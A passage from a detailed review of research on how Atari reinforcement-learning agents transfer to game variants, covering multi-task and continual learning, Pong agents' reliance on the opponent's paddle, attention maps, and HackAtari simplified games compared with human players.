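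In Freeway, the agent that transferred best to a variant had usually trained on the one with the same traffic and the opposite collision penalty. The agent trained on m1d1 scored 26.7 on m1d0, slightly above the m1d0 specialist. Few other agents did at all well on m1d0, so Freeway agents seem to transfer mostly knowledge of a particular traffic pattern.

The researchers then compared several rules for choosing which trained agent to use on a new variant. One rule was to take the three agents that do best on that variant and play each episode with one of them at random. Its median score was over 40% of the specialists' in every game, better than the default-trained agent's. In Breakout, picking any other variant's agent at random was worse than using the default-trained agent, so the benefit comes from choosing well, not just from avoiding the default.

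A score above 40% can come from sources that perform very unevenly. For Freeway m1d0, the best source reaches 103% of the specialist's score and the next two in the published matrix reach 19% and 17%, for an average of about 47%. The rule also requires a collection of trained specialists and enough play on the new variant to rank them. The resulting score measures how much useful skill exists somewhere in the collection, but an agent facing an unfamiliar variant would still have to find that skill.

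Later work on continual learning, in which an agent faces a series of tasks one after another, has kept using these game modes. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides a check on source selection with a different algorithm, PPO, on ten modes of Space Invaders and seven of Freeway. It measures how much an earlier task helps with

forward transfer = (A − B) / (1 − B)

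where A is the average success rate while the agent learns the new task and B is the same average for an agent learning from scratch. A value of 0 means that the earlier task made no difference, and 1 means that the agent succeeded from the first step. When agents fine-tuned from the most helpful earlier mode, the average was 0.70 in Space Invaders and 0.67 in Freeway. On a series of robot-arm tasks it was −0.06, so there even the best available source slightly slowed learning down. A well-chosen source is therefore not bound to help, and the large gains in the Atari games depend on how much their modes have in common.

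## Training on several variants before meeting a new one

In Space Invaders, an agent trained with moving shields coped better with fixed ones than the default-trained agent did with moving ones. Training on several variants might likewise favour tactics that still work when the game changes. Taiga, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Investigating Multi-task Pretraining and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained IMPALA agents on several variants of one game, then tested and fine-tuned them on variants they had held back.

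### Why they stayed within one game

IMPALA suits this design because many copies of the agent collect its play, and the experimenter can give them different tasks. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) describes a version in which each copy plays 100 steps with the latest network and adds the recording to a shared queue. The central learner draws its batches from this queue, so one batch may contain both light and heavy Freeway traffic, and the update is a compromise between them.

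That compromise can work poorly when the tasks have little in common, because a correction that helps in one game may hurt performance in another, a problem researchers call interference. In *IMPALA* (2018), one network trained on 57 Atari games reached a human-normalised score of 176.9%, compared with 957.6% for separate networks trained on one game each. Interference may not account for the whole gap, since the single network also has to fit all 57 games into one set of weights.

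Newer methods have reduced the problem. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) reports that a single agent trained on 26 Atari games had a higher mean score than 26 single-game agents, though a slightly lower median. Large gains in a few games, such as Seaquest, can raise the mean without raising the median.

Variants of one game share their controls and most of their objects, so fewer corrections conflict, but some still do. In Freeway, for example, the screen doesn't show the collision penalty until a vehicle hits the chicken. Two identical screens can therefore have different correct values, and a network that receives only the last few frames can only learn a value in between.

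### More variants with the same amount of play

Taiga and colleagues compared agents with equal amounts of pretraining data. For example, an agent could train on one variant for 200 million frames or on ten variants for 20 million each. Otherwise, an agent with more variants might do better just because it had trained longer. Taiga and colleagues found that agents trained on more variants generalised better, even though they trained less on each one.

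This is good evidence that variety helps, but it doesn't show how. The agent may learn what the variants have in common, or a larger set may be more likely to include a close relative of the test variant. In Freeway, Rusu and colleagues found that the best source for a variant was usually the one with the same traffic and the opposite collision penalty. Freeway has 16 versions, so after one is set aside for testing, a random pick of two from the other 15 has a 13% chance of including that match, and a pick of eight has a 53% chance. Average transfer could rise for this reason even if the agents learned nothing beyond the versions they had played. Leaving the match out of every pretraining set would test this explanation.

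The advantage could also persist after 200 million frames of fine-tuning on the new variant. This is surprising because a full training budget could be enough to erase differences from earlier training. A workshop version of the study described the advantage as sometimes larger after fine-tuning than in the zero-shot test, but the 2023 version says only that it "can still be present".

Taiga and colleagues take the lasting advantage as a sign that varied training gives the network better internal features. In the workshop version, they suggest that scores after fine-tuning may be the more appropriate measure of generalisation. Those scores measure how good a starting point the network is, but 200 million frames of practice can hide a complete failure when the agent first plays the variant. The zero-shot score is still needed to measure how an agent copes with an unannounced change.

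### Network size and the form of the values

Taiga and colleagues also found that larger networks became critical as the number of pretraining variants grew. The 2018 IMPALA experiments had already shown that larger networks help with single games. Specialists with a deep network scored 957.6%, about twice the 466.4% of those with a shallow one.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes*, give figures for a related case, one network that learns 40 different games. They varied both the network's size and the way it represents values. Some versions output one number per action, as DQN does, while others use C51, which outputs a probability for each of a fixed set of possible returns. These are the median human-normalised scores:

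| Form of the values | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 (larger) |
|---|---|---|
| One number, squared error | 41.1% | 59.5% |
| Probabilities over returns (C51) | 53.5% | 98.9% |

The larger network adds 18 points with squared error and 45 points with C51, so the benefit of a larger network depends heavily on how it learns. It also depends on the type of network. Kumar and colleagues report that the convolutional design associated with IMPALA got worse as it grew, while the ResNets improved. They could run each of their main experiments only once because of the cost, so the exact figures are uncertain.

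They were unsure whether C51 helped because it models the whole spread of returns or because it turns a numerical prediction into a choice among categories. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) tested the use of categories without modelling the spread of returns. Their best method, HL-Gauss, starts from an ordinary DQN target and blurs it over neighbouring categories. If the categories are whole numbers and the target is 3.5, as in the earlier Breakout example, the recommended amount of blur means the network should assign about 41% to each of 3 and 4, 9% to each of 2 and 5, and almost all of the small remainder to 1 and 6, which keeps the average at 3.5.

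This method scored 1.8 to 2.1 times as high as squared error in multi-task Atari set-ups from Kumar and colleagues and from Taiga and colleagues. The categories therefore seem to help even when the network doesn't model the spread of returns. This is probably in part because squared error makes larger corrections for larger errors, so a game with values in the hundreds can dominate training over a game with values near 1. With categories, the correction to each output is the difference between two probabilities, so it can't exceed 1. *Stop Regressing* puts more emphasis on how categories handle noisy and shifting targets better. That benefit should matter more than the limit on corrections for variants of a single game, where values tend to have similar ranges.

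### A 40-game network on new variants

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether their 40-game network, trained with a method they call Scaled Q-learning, could adapt quickly to variants. The network learned offline, using only recordings of DQN agents in training.

Offline learning has a particular danger. If the network overrates an action that the recordings never contain, it can't try the action and discover the mistake. Kumar and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the usual error:

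penalty = α · (log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here a is the recorded action, the sum runs over all available actions a′, and α is 0.05. Suppose there are two actions, and the network gives the recorded one a value of 2 and the other a value of 5. The bracket is then about 3.05, and training lowers the 5 and raises the 2. If the values are swapped, so that the recorded action has the 5, the bracket is only about 0.05. The network thus learns to give lower values to actions for which the recordings provide no evidence. Trained on recordings that averaged 51% of human level, the network reached 77.8%, measured by the interquartile mean.

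For the test on variants, the researchers kept the part of the pretrained network that processes images and gave the later layers new random weights. They then trained the network for 3 million frames on each of three variants from the 2018 DQN experiment: harder traffic in Freeway, a later starting level in Hero and the invisible wall in Breakout. The pretraining had included only the default versions. The pretrained network clearly outperformed both the same network trained from scratch for 3 million frames and the 2018 DQN agents, which had trained for 50 million.

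The first comparison is more convincing because only the starting weights differ. DQN was a weak baseline, at least in Freeway, where it had done worse on this variant than an agent that always takes the same action. Each result comes from only two runs.

The gain in the Freeway test is better evidence of reusable knowledge about the image than the DQN experiment, where fine-tuning might have worked only because the agent had a habit of going up. In the Freeway test, the layers that turn features into action values started from random weights, so such a habit is unlikely to have survived.

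Kumar and Levine (2023), in *Pre-training generalist agents using offline reinforcement learning*, suggest that the network had learned something about how the games work, beyond better visual features. They point out that a network pretrained only to fill in missing parts of game images did much worse on the variants. But that network had a different architecture, and the researchers froze its image-processing weights during fine-tuning. Either difference could have hurt its performance.

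It is also unclear whether the improvement came from the variety of games. Kumar and colleagues did not test a network of the same size pretrained only on default Freeway and then fine-tuned on the Freeway variant. If that network did equally well, the other 39 games would have contributed nothing. This is a real possibility, because Rusu and colleagues had already obtained large gains from a single default game. Kumar and colleagues also made a preliminary attempt to fine-tune their pretrained networks through play on Space Invaders, a game missing from the pretraining set, but none of the networks did well.

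### Switching modes during training

Multi-task training mixes the variants together, whereas continual learning presents them one at a time. In *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning*, agents worked through the ten Space Invaders modes and seven Freeway modes in sequence, at 1 million steps per mode. Success means reaching a score threshold set for the mode. After the last mode, the average success rates over all the modes were:

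| Method | Space Invaders | Freeway |
|---|---|---|
| One network, fine-tuned on each mode in turn | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| The same, with a copy saved after each mode | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| CompoNet | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The first two rows come from the same kind of training and differ only in whether the test uses the final network or the copy saved for each mode, so the gap between them measures forgetting. The agent learned nearly every Space Invaders mode, but its final network could no longer play many of them. Training on variants in sequence evidently doesn't teach the network a single way of playing that works for all of them.

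A longer history also didn't make new modes much easier to learn. Fine-tuning through the whole sequence gave a forward transfer of 0.73 in Space Invaders and 0.64 in Freeway, close to the 0.70 and 0.67 from the single most helpful earlier mode. Using the whole sequence does avoid the need to find out which earlier mode is best.

CompoNet does better in Freeway, with a forward transfer of 0.80. It freezes the network for each finished mode and adds a new module for the next. The new module can copy an earlier network's choice of action, blend the choices of several networks, or override them with its own. Training on several modes can therefore help more than training on the best single mode, if the agent keeps everything it learned available. However, the experimenter has to tell CompoNet when the mode changes and which mode it is in.

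Switching between variants can also damage an agent's ability to learn, an effect researchers call loss of plasticity. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeatedly cycled a Rainbow agent through ten modes of Breakout. The agent's performance suffered most in modes 4, 8, 20 and 36, which change the ball's movement more than the others do. The player can catch the ball in mode 8 and steer it in flight in the other three. The same experiment in Freeway and Space Invaders produced no clear loss.

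Later continual-learning studies, including *Continual Knowledge Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), use Atari tasks from Space Invaders and Freeway. They therefore leave out the one game of the three in which switching modes was clearly harmful.

*Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) found that greater diversity improved transfer across a single change of tasks. Over ten successive sets of tasks, agents kept improving at moderate diversity (16² on the study's scale), but high diversity (256²) made new sets harder to learn. None of the continual-learning methods tested removed this effect. Atari's switches offer far less diversity than the higher level, so the finding matters more for games that a program can vary without limit.

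### How much variety the switches can offer

Most Atari games have too few variants for this kind of training. Asteroids, Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway account for 138 of the 414 combinations. The other 44 games with more than one combination average about six each. Hero has five versions, so an agent that trains on three can be tested on only two new ones. Researchers can therefore study the effect of the number of training variants in only a handful of games, unless they rebuild a game so that its settings can change at random in every episode.

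Even the games with many variants contain few separate changes. The 32 versions of Space Invaders combine five changes, each present in half of the versions. Five versions picked at random have a 98% chance of including any given change at least once, so a held-out variant will usually be a new combination of changes the agent has already seen. The ten modes in the continual-learning sequence have the same structure. If the agent starts with the default and meets the modes in numerical order, only modes 1, 2, 4 and 8 introduce a new change, and the other five recombine earlier ones.

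New combinations are still a real test because changes can interact, but the agent has already practised with each change. A stricter design would leave one change out of training entirely, for example by training on the 16 versions with visible invaders and testing on the 16 with invisible ones.

An agent that does well on a held-out version after training on 16 others shows that the algorithm can learn adaptable play when training rewards it. Experiments that train only on the default game test what an agent learns when nothing in its training requires adaptability. Their results matter most for changes that the designer did not foresee and so could not include in training.

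## Pong with a motionless or hidden opponent

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down and try to hit a ball past each other. The agent controls the right paddle, the console controls the left, and the first to 21 points wins. The score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21, and good agents score close to 21.

Many of these agents play badly when the opponent is hidden or stops moving. They seem to have learned a shortcut, using the opponent's paddle as a cue. This works in training only because the paddle's position happens to correlate with that of the ball, which is what matters.

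### How the opponent gives away the ball's position

The console's paddle moves up if the ball is above it and down if the ball is below it, even while the ball is flying away, so its height follows the ball's with a small delay. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded both heights every 10 frames. They found a correlation of 0.996, where 1 would mean that either height could be calculated exactly from the other.

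A rough calculation shows how useful this is to an agent. If the ball's height varies evenly over the 156 pixels of the court, its standard deviation is about 45 pixels, and the typical error in predicting it from the opponent's height is

√(1 − 0.996²) × 45 ≈ 4 pixels

The agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall, so its center can be off by up to 8 pixels and still hit the ball. An agent that copied the opponent's vertical position would therefore return most shots without using the ball's position. The correlation between the opponent's and the ball's vertical positions may be weaker when a skilled agent plays, because its steeper shots are harder for the opponent to follow.

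### How the shortcut came to light

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues found the shortcut using SCoBots, agents whose decisions a person can read. A SCoBot receives a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels. Fixed formulas turn the list into relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects, and a small neural network trained with PPO uses these relations to choose actions. Another program then converts the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action.

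On the Pong screen the researchers examined, the tree chose its action from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers suggest that the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable cue because the ball flickers. That explanation fits agents that learn from pixels better than it fits SCoBots, which got object positions from the console's memory.

One path through one tree is only weak evidence, and it doesn't show how ordinary networks behave, so the researchers also tested agents that learn from pixels. On default Pong, their PPO agents averaged 16.4 and the SCoBots 17.2, both above the human reference score of 14.6. When the opponent became invisible but kept playing as usual, both kinds of agent dropped to about the level of random play, which scores −20.7 on the default game. DQN agents had similar drops.

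A player who watches the ball should still be able to return it when the opponent is invisible. But the agents had never seen a screen without a left-hand paddle, and a network can perform badly on an unfamiliar image for reasons unrelated to the shortcut of tracking the opponent's paddle. A motionless opponent makes a cleaner test because all the usual objects stay on the screen and only the paddle's position becomes misleading.

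### Stopping the opponent with a memory edit

Pong has no setting that holds the opponent still, so the researchers built one by editing the game's memory. The method has four steps:

1. **Find the byte that controls the opponent's height.** Pong keeps this height in two bytes, numbered 21 and 50, as Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) explain in *HackAtari*, the paper that introduced their collection of edited games. The game ignores a new value in byte 50 and overwrites it at the next step. A new value in byte 21 does change what the opponent does.
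2. **Find the byte that holds the ball's horizontal speed.** A positive value means that the ball is moving right, towards the agent.
3. **While the speed is positive, undo the opponent's moves.** After each step, the edit replaces the opponent's height with its previous value.
4. **When the ball turns back towards the opponent, do nothing.** The console's paddle then plays normally again.

If the opponent hits the ball at height 100 and the ball then moves downwards, the game moves the opponent's paddle to 102 to follow it. The edit writes 100 back, and this repeats at every step until the agent returns the ball. An earlier version of the edit had the same effect but worked out the ball's direction by comparing its positions at successive steps.

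The edit does not change the ball, the agent's paddle or the scoring. If anything, it should make the game easier, because the opponent starts moving toward each return from wherever it last hit the ball.

*JAXtari* (2026) includes a rewritten version of Pong with a built-in option for a motionless opponent. It also has an option for an opponent that moves at random, which would be a useful second test because the paddle would keep moving, as it does in training, but would no longer indicate where the ball is.

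### Scores against the motionless opponent

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues ran this test on six kinds of agent as part of a larger study of edited games, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025). All six had trained on default Pong for 200 million frames. Most were pretrained agents from public collections, so the result does not depend on one laboratory's training. Each score below is an interquartile mean over 30 episodes, and the retained score uses random play (−20.6) as its baseline. M-DQN and i-DQN are later versions of DQN.

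| Agent | Default Pong | Motionless opponent | Retained score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | 14% |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 | 11% |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | 7% |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | 30% |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | 15% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | 90% |

A score of −15 corresponds to losing by 21 points to 6. Five of the six agents went from winning to losing heavily.

Agents trained from scratch on the variant play it well, so its difficulty does not explain the poor scores of agents trained on the default game. In the *HackAtari* paper, PPO agents trained on default Pong for 10 million frames scored 16.0 on that game and −12.6 against the motionless opponent. PPO agents trained on the variant for the same number of frames scored 18.1 on it. On the variant, the default-trained agents improved on random play by only 20% as much as the variant-trained agents did. People also did slightly better on the variant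 than on the default game.

IMPALA is an exception. Its drop from 9 to 6 is within measurement uncertainty, and its modest default score doesn't explain this, since C51 started even lower and still dropped sharply. Blüml and colleagues' conclusion that deep agents "consistently rely on shortcut learning" is too strong for IMPALA in this game.

They suggest that IMPALA may owe its robustness to the way it collects play, corrects for out-of-date copies or updates its network. The network itself could also be the reason, but the comparison with PPO can't show whether it is, because PPO used the same network as DQN according to the main text and an IMPALA-style network according to the appendix. Training both algorithms with each network would separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the network. The form of the input also seems to matter, because two sets of PPO agents that saw simplified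 masks of the objects instead of the full picture still scored 12 against the motionless opponent.

The final score is imperfect evidence of a shortcut because it combines returning the ball with winning the point. An agent has a good reason to look at the opponent when it aims, so freezing the opponent could spoil its aim without affecting its ability to reach the ball. I doubt this explains much, because an agent that kept returning the ball would not lose 21 to 6. Still, counting returns would be a more direct measure. Checking whether the agent's paddle goes to the height where the opponent stopped would be even better, since an agent using the shortcut should move it there. That agent would still return level shots, because they arrive at the opponent's height, and this may be how the agents win a few points.

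### Why attention maps did not reveal it

An attention map, also called an importance or saliency map, marks the parts of the screen that most influence a network's output. Before the opponent test, the maps for PPO and DQN agents in Pong highlighted the ball and both paddles, the objects a person would expect a good player to watch.

A map shows which objects the network depends on, but not how it uses them. One agent might move to the ball's height and look at the opponent to decide where to aim. Another might move to the opponent's height and look at the ball only to time its shot. Both depend on the ball and both paddles, so their maps could look the same, but only the second agent fails when the opponent stops.

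Delfosse and colleagues take their result as a reason to doubt that such maps are faithful to the network. I think this puts too much blame on the maps, which correctly marked the opponent's paddle as important. The mistake was to assume that the agent used the paddle for aiming. The decision tree was more informative because it showed the relation behind the action, and the edited game then tested that explanation.

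Researchers often skip this second step. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder et al., 2025) cites an earlier review which found that researchers had tested only 7% of such interpretations by experiment.

### Attention over the course of training

Beylier and colleagues aimed to make attention maps more reliable by quantifying them and checking them against behaviour. They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. DQN and QR-DQN learn from stored play, while PPO and A2C (a relative of A3C) learn from fresh play. All the agents had the same network design.

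Their main method passes the network's output backwards, layer by layer, giving each unit a share, called its relevance, in proportion to what it contributed. If a unit has a relevance of 10, and two units below it contributed 3 and 1 to its activity, they receive 7.5 and 2.5. At the input layer, every pixel has a share. The researchers added up the shares for each object, such as the ball or the bricks, and averaged them over a fixed set of 50 screens. Because the screens stayed the same throughout training, any change in the result had to come from the network.

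In Breakout, the attention of all four algorithms first moved away from the bricks and the score display towards the ball and the paddle, even before the agents' scores improved much. DQN and QR-DQN later shifted attention back to the bricks, which ended up with about 60% of it, compared with about 20% for PPO and A2C. The game score alone would not have revealed this difference, since QR-DQN scored about as well as PPO and A2C.

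The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks and measured

change = (score after recolouring − normal score) / normal score

The change approached −1 for DQN and QR-DQN, meaning they failed almost completely, and was about 0 for PPO and A2C. As a control, the researchers recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover a similar number of pixels. The recolouring had no measurable effect on any algorithm.

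The control makes this much better evidence than a map alone, because the agents failed only when the change affected something they attended to. But the four algorithms fall into only two groups, and those groups differ in more than their attention to bricks. Comparing individual agents trained with the same algorithm would show whether those that attend more to the bricks are also more affected by the change.

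The result also doesn't hold for every DQN agent. When Blüml and colleagues turned all the bricks red, their DQN agent scored 144, compared with 123 on the default game. This agent may have relied less on the bricks, but they did not measure its attention. The choice of colour may also matter, because a new colour of similar brightness may barely change the input to agents that receive the screen in greyscale.

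Beylier and colleagues also built their own version of Pong, with an optional second ball that earned no reward. A2C agents continued to give this ball some attention, and when they could reach only one of the two balls, they sometimes went for the unrewarded one. So attention can reveal a distraction that affects behaviour. But the researchers ran their recolouring test only in Breakout, and their Pong results don't show whether an agent uses the opponent to find the ball.

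### Removing the shortcut

The most direct way to stop agents from relying on the opponent is to train them without information about it. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects that SCoBots receive and trained them again. These agents scored 17.5 on default Pong, about the same as the 17.2 of SCoBots that could see the opponent, and they could also play when it was hidden.

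The second result was almost guaranteed, since hiding the opponent changes nothing for an agent that never receives its position. The first is more informative because it shows that an agent can win without knowing where the opponent is. The agent wins by hitting the ball with the edge of the paddle, which sends it off at an angle too steep for the opponent to follow. However, this remedy only works if someone has already found the shortcut and can remove the cue from the input.

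The researchers also tried a bonus reward for keeping the paddle close to the ball's height, mainly to speed up early learning. It cut the average wait for a winning shot from about 2,230 steps to 820. They report that agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent. I find this harder to explain than the first remedy, because an agent that copied the opponent would stay within a few pixels of the ball's height and collect nearly the whole bonus. The bonus strengthens the incentive to follow the ball but doesn't separate the ball's position from the opponent's as cues, so this remedy has to be tested against a motionless opponent.

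*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead trains a modified DQN on recordings of another player. That player constantly checks the scoreboard and the opponent's paddle, but parts of the picture are masked for the DQN. The resulting agent tracked the ball rather than the opponent and beat the console by placing shots in the corners.

Training against the motionless opponent also breaks the link between the two cues, and it requires no list of objects or new algorithm. The PPO agents trained this way scored 18.1, so an ordinary network can learn to return the ball without this shortcut. Testing them against the normal opponent would show whether they still rely on the ball when the easier cue is available again.

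## Simplified games played by agents and by people

The motionless opponent in Pong comes from HackAtari, a collection of 50 variants of 16 games that Delfosse and colleagues released in 2024. Blüml and colleagues later enlarged it to more than 200 variants of 33 games. They used it to find out whether agents also fail on easier versions of other games, and how people cope with the same changes.

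### Why make a game easier

An agent may score lower in faster traffic only because faster traffic is harder. Ruling this out with a baseline means training a new agent from scratch on every variant, so Blüml and colleagues concentrated on simplifications, which are variants that should be no harder for people than the default game. For example, a player who has learned to cross a busy road should also be able to cross an empty one, so added difficulty can't explain a lower score.

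This works only if the variant is also easier for the agent. An enemy can be both a danger and a source of points, so removing it may make the game safer for a person but leave a learning program almost nothing to learn from. This matters for some of the most dramatic results.

### What the edits change

Four of the edits give an idea of the range:

- **Freeway with stopped cars:** The cars stay visible but no longer move, and the chicken can walk straight across.
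- **Frostbite with still ice:** The player builds an igloo by jumping between blocks of ice that normally drift sideways. The edit holds the blocks in place, so the jumps need less timing.
- **Kangaroo without enemies:** A mother kangaroo climbs towards her joey while monkeys attack her and coconuts fall. The edit removes the monkeys and the coconuts.
- **Space Invaders with shifted shields:** The shields move by one or three pixels, which makes the game neither easier nor harder.

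The last change shifts the shields by one pixel. The screen is 160 pixels wide, and agents usually receive it shrunk to 84 by 84, so the shields move by only about half a pixel in the network's input. An agent might need new tactics in the experiment by Rusu and colleagues, where the shields kept moving during play, but it needs none for a small fixed shift.

Most HackAtari variants edit the game's memory, either after every step or only when a game starts. The software can also replace the reward, because the agent receives it from outside the cartridge. In Seaquest, for example, the player commands a submarine and normally earns points for shooting enemies but not for picking up a diver. Delfosse and colleagues had ChatGPT 3.5 write a reward function that favoured rescuing divers, and PPO agents learned from it. Changing the reward changes the goal of the game, so an agent that keeps playing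 as before has not failed in the same sense as one that can't cross an empty road.

### Scores from the 2024 release

The first HackAtari experiments used PPO agents trained for 10 million frames, with three random seeds. Their major strength is that Delfosse and colleagues also trained agents on the variants. The human scores are averages over at least three people per game.

| Variant | PPO on the default game | The same agents on the variant | PPO trained on the variant | People on the default game | People on the variant |
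|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Boxing, one usable arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Frostbite, still ice | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 | 29,360 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 |
| Freeway, equal car speeds | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Freeway, black cars | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
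| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |

Ms. Pac-Man gives the clearest evidence of a failure to transfer. Agents trained in a different maze do about as well there as default-trained agents do in the original, so the different maze is not much harder to learn. When the default-trained agents are moved to it, they keep only 15% of their score after subtracting random play. Delfosse and colleagues conclude that these agents remembered a pattern instead of learning to navigate. However, changing the maze does not really simplify the game, and neither does removing an arm in Boxing, where people also did worse.

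In Frostbite, the verdict depends on the ratio. Random play scores about 59 points on the variant. With that as the floor, the default-trained agents have a retained score of 81%, which looks like a small loss. But they reach only 22% of the from-scratch baseline:

(265 − 59) / (991 − 59) ≈ 0.22

So the agents could still do most of what they had done before but hardly benefited from the still ice. People scored six times as many points. The results for Space Invaders without shields are similar, with a retained score of 63% and 36% of the baseline.

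In Freeway, the default-trained agents' score fell to 20.4 when all cars moved at the same speed, even though this should make the game easier because the player no longer has to judge each lane separately. That is slightly below the 21.0 that the best constant action earns on the default game. The agents had evidently relied on the usual speed differences between lanes to cross.

### The zeros in Kangaroo and Donkey Kong

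The score of agents trained on the default game dropped from 1,838 points to zero when the enemies were removed. Agents trained from scratch on the version without enemies also scored zero after 10 million frames, so the default-trained agents did no worse than they did.

The way these games award points explains this. In Kangaroo, punching monkeys earns about 4.5 times as many points as reaching the joey, which is the goal given in the game's manual, so PPO agents learn to punch monkeys. Without monkeys, an agent has to climb to the joey, and a new agent acting at random almost never gets that far, so PPO does not learn this version. The same thing happened in a version of Seaquest without enemies, where the only remaining reward comes from saving six divers.

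Delfosse and colleagues tested this with another edit to Kangaroo. They removed the enemies and also started the agent on a random floor, so that it sometimes began close to the joey. PPO then learned to reach the joey. It was therefore capable of the task, but had lacked a first reward to learn from.

The zero therefore shows that an agent can score well in Kangaroo without having learned what the game is about. Calling it a failure to transfer to an easier task is misleading, because the edit removed what the agent had trained to do and left a task it had never learned.

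Freeway with stopped cars doesn't have this problem. The reward still comes from reaching the far side, and agents playing randomly reach it much sooner. In one experiment, C51 agents that chose a new action at every frame failed to learn default Freeway in 10 million steps. Those trained for 7 million steps with stopped cars and then 3 million with normal traffic learned both to cross and to avoid the cars. Stopping the cars makes the game easier for both people and learning programs, so this variant is a much fairer test.

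### The 2025 agent results

Blüml and colleagues tested the six kinds of agent from the Pong comparison on 17 games, again with 30 episodes per test and at least three seeds. The argument from simplifications is meant to make it unnecessary to train an agent on each variant as a baseline. The Kangaroo result suggests that this baseline is still needed when an edit removes a source of points.

All six algorithms lost a lot on average. On the human-normalised scale, the Blüml and colleagues poster gives these drops:

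| Agent | Average drop in human-normalised score |
|---|---|
| M-DQN | 1.4 |
| C51 | 1.4 |
| DQN | 1.3 |
| PPO | 1.2 |
| i-DQN | 1.0 |
| IMPALA | 0.5 |

Agents also failed at Freeway when the cars were stopped, a leading example on the Blüml and colleagues project page. As with DQN in heavier traffic, the chicken may fail to cross because the agent has a habit of waiting for cars. Recording where the chicken stops would show whether this is right.

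IMPALA's results are harder to judge. Its average was above human level, yet its score fell by more than half on 10 of 15 games. Both can be true because the human-normalised score has no upper limit. An agent that plays at three times human level and then loses 60% of its score is still at 1.2 times human level. Whether that is a good result depends on whether the question is how well the agent plays the variant or how much of its skill survived the change. The title's claim that agents are "not even close to Human Intelligence" rests on the second question.

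The per-game figures show performance change, which is the retained score minus 1, calculated after subtracting the score of random play. A value of 0% means no change, and −100% means the agent scores no better than random play. In Bowling, IMPALA's drop appears only when the random-play score is subtracted.

The measure is also lopsided, because a player who falls to the level of random play has lost 100%, while gains have no limit. The largest gain on the poster is 7,064%. Such large gains are easy to get when a player starts only slightly better than random. Suppose random play earns 10 points, and a beginner scores 12 on the default game and 52 on the variant. The beginner's margin over random play rises from 2 points to 42, a gain of 2,000%. The improvement is real, but the percentage is so large mostly because the first score was poor. Counting the games in which scores rose or fell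 is therefore safer than averaging these percentages.

### The human study

Blüml and colleagues also tested people on 15 of the games. Each participant practised the original game, played it for a score, and then played the variant for a score. On average, people scored higher on the variant in 13 games, slightly lower in Bank Heist, and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man.

The paper gives the number of participants as 128 in one place and 134 in another. The lower number is probably correct, because the appendix reports that 160 people completed the study and the researchers kept 128. If each person played a single game, each game had eight or nine players, which is enough to detect a sixfold gain but too few to conclude much about a slight fall like the one on Bank Heist.

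The fall on Ms. Pac-Man matters more because the argument requires variants that are no harder for people. Based on the study's measurements, this variant may be harder for them, so difficulty could explain part of an agent's loss on it. The poster separates the variants into "Strict Simplification" and "No Difficulty Change", and the case against the agents is strongest for the first group.

### Practice between the two tests

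Everyone played the original first and the variant second. The agents had stopped learning before either test, but the people were still learning as they played. The people's scores on the variant therefore include any effect of practice on the original, and there is no way to subtract that effect with this design.

The smaller human study from 2024 suggests how large this effect could be. Participants played a game until they felt comfortable, then played the original for five minutes, and then the variant. In Freeway, painting all the cars black raised their average by 35%, from 21.7 to 29.3, although there is no obvious reason black cars would be that much easier to avoid. Giving the cars equal speeds, which should help, raised the average by only 0.7 points. With so few players, some of the 35% gain is surely noise, but practice is a natural explanation for the rest. The players also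 had plenty of room to improve, since their 21.7 on default Freeway was barely more than the best score from repeating a single action.

The Breakout result in the 2025 study supports the same conclusion. The agents' variant had a wall of red bricks, which did not make the game easier. Breakout is one of the 13 games on which people did better, so if they played the same variant, they improved without the game being easier.

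Practice can't explain the whole contrast between people and agents. Suppose practice raises scores by 35%, as in Freeway with black cars, and the variant alone would have halved a person's score. The person would still score only about 68% of the original (0.5 × 1.35), which is an obvious fall. In the 2024 Ms. Pac-Man test, PPO lost 80% of its score. Practice would have to raise people's scores fivefold in a few minutes to hide a loss that large. Practice can turn a small loss into a small gain, so the count of 13 out of 15 is probably too favourable to people, but the finding that their scores didn't generally collapse is much more secure.

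A better design would have half the participants play the variant first. Another option is to add a control group that plays the original twice. If the control group's second score were 15% higher than its first, and the people who switched to the variant gained 20%, the change in the game would account for a gain of only about 4% (1.20 / 1.15 ≈ 1.04). Either design would also control for tiredness, which lowers second scores.

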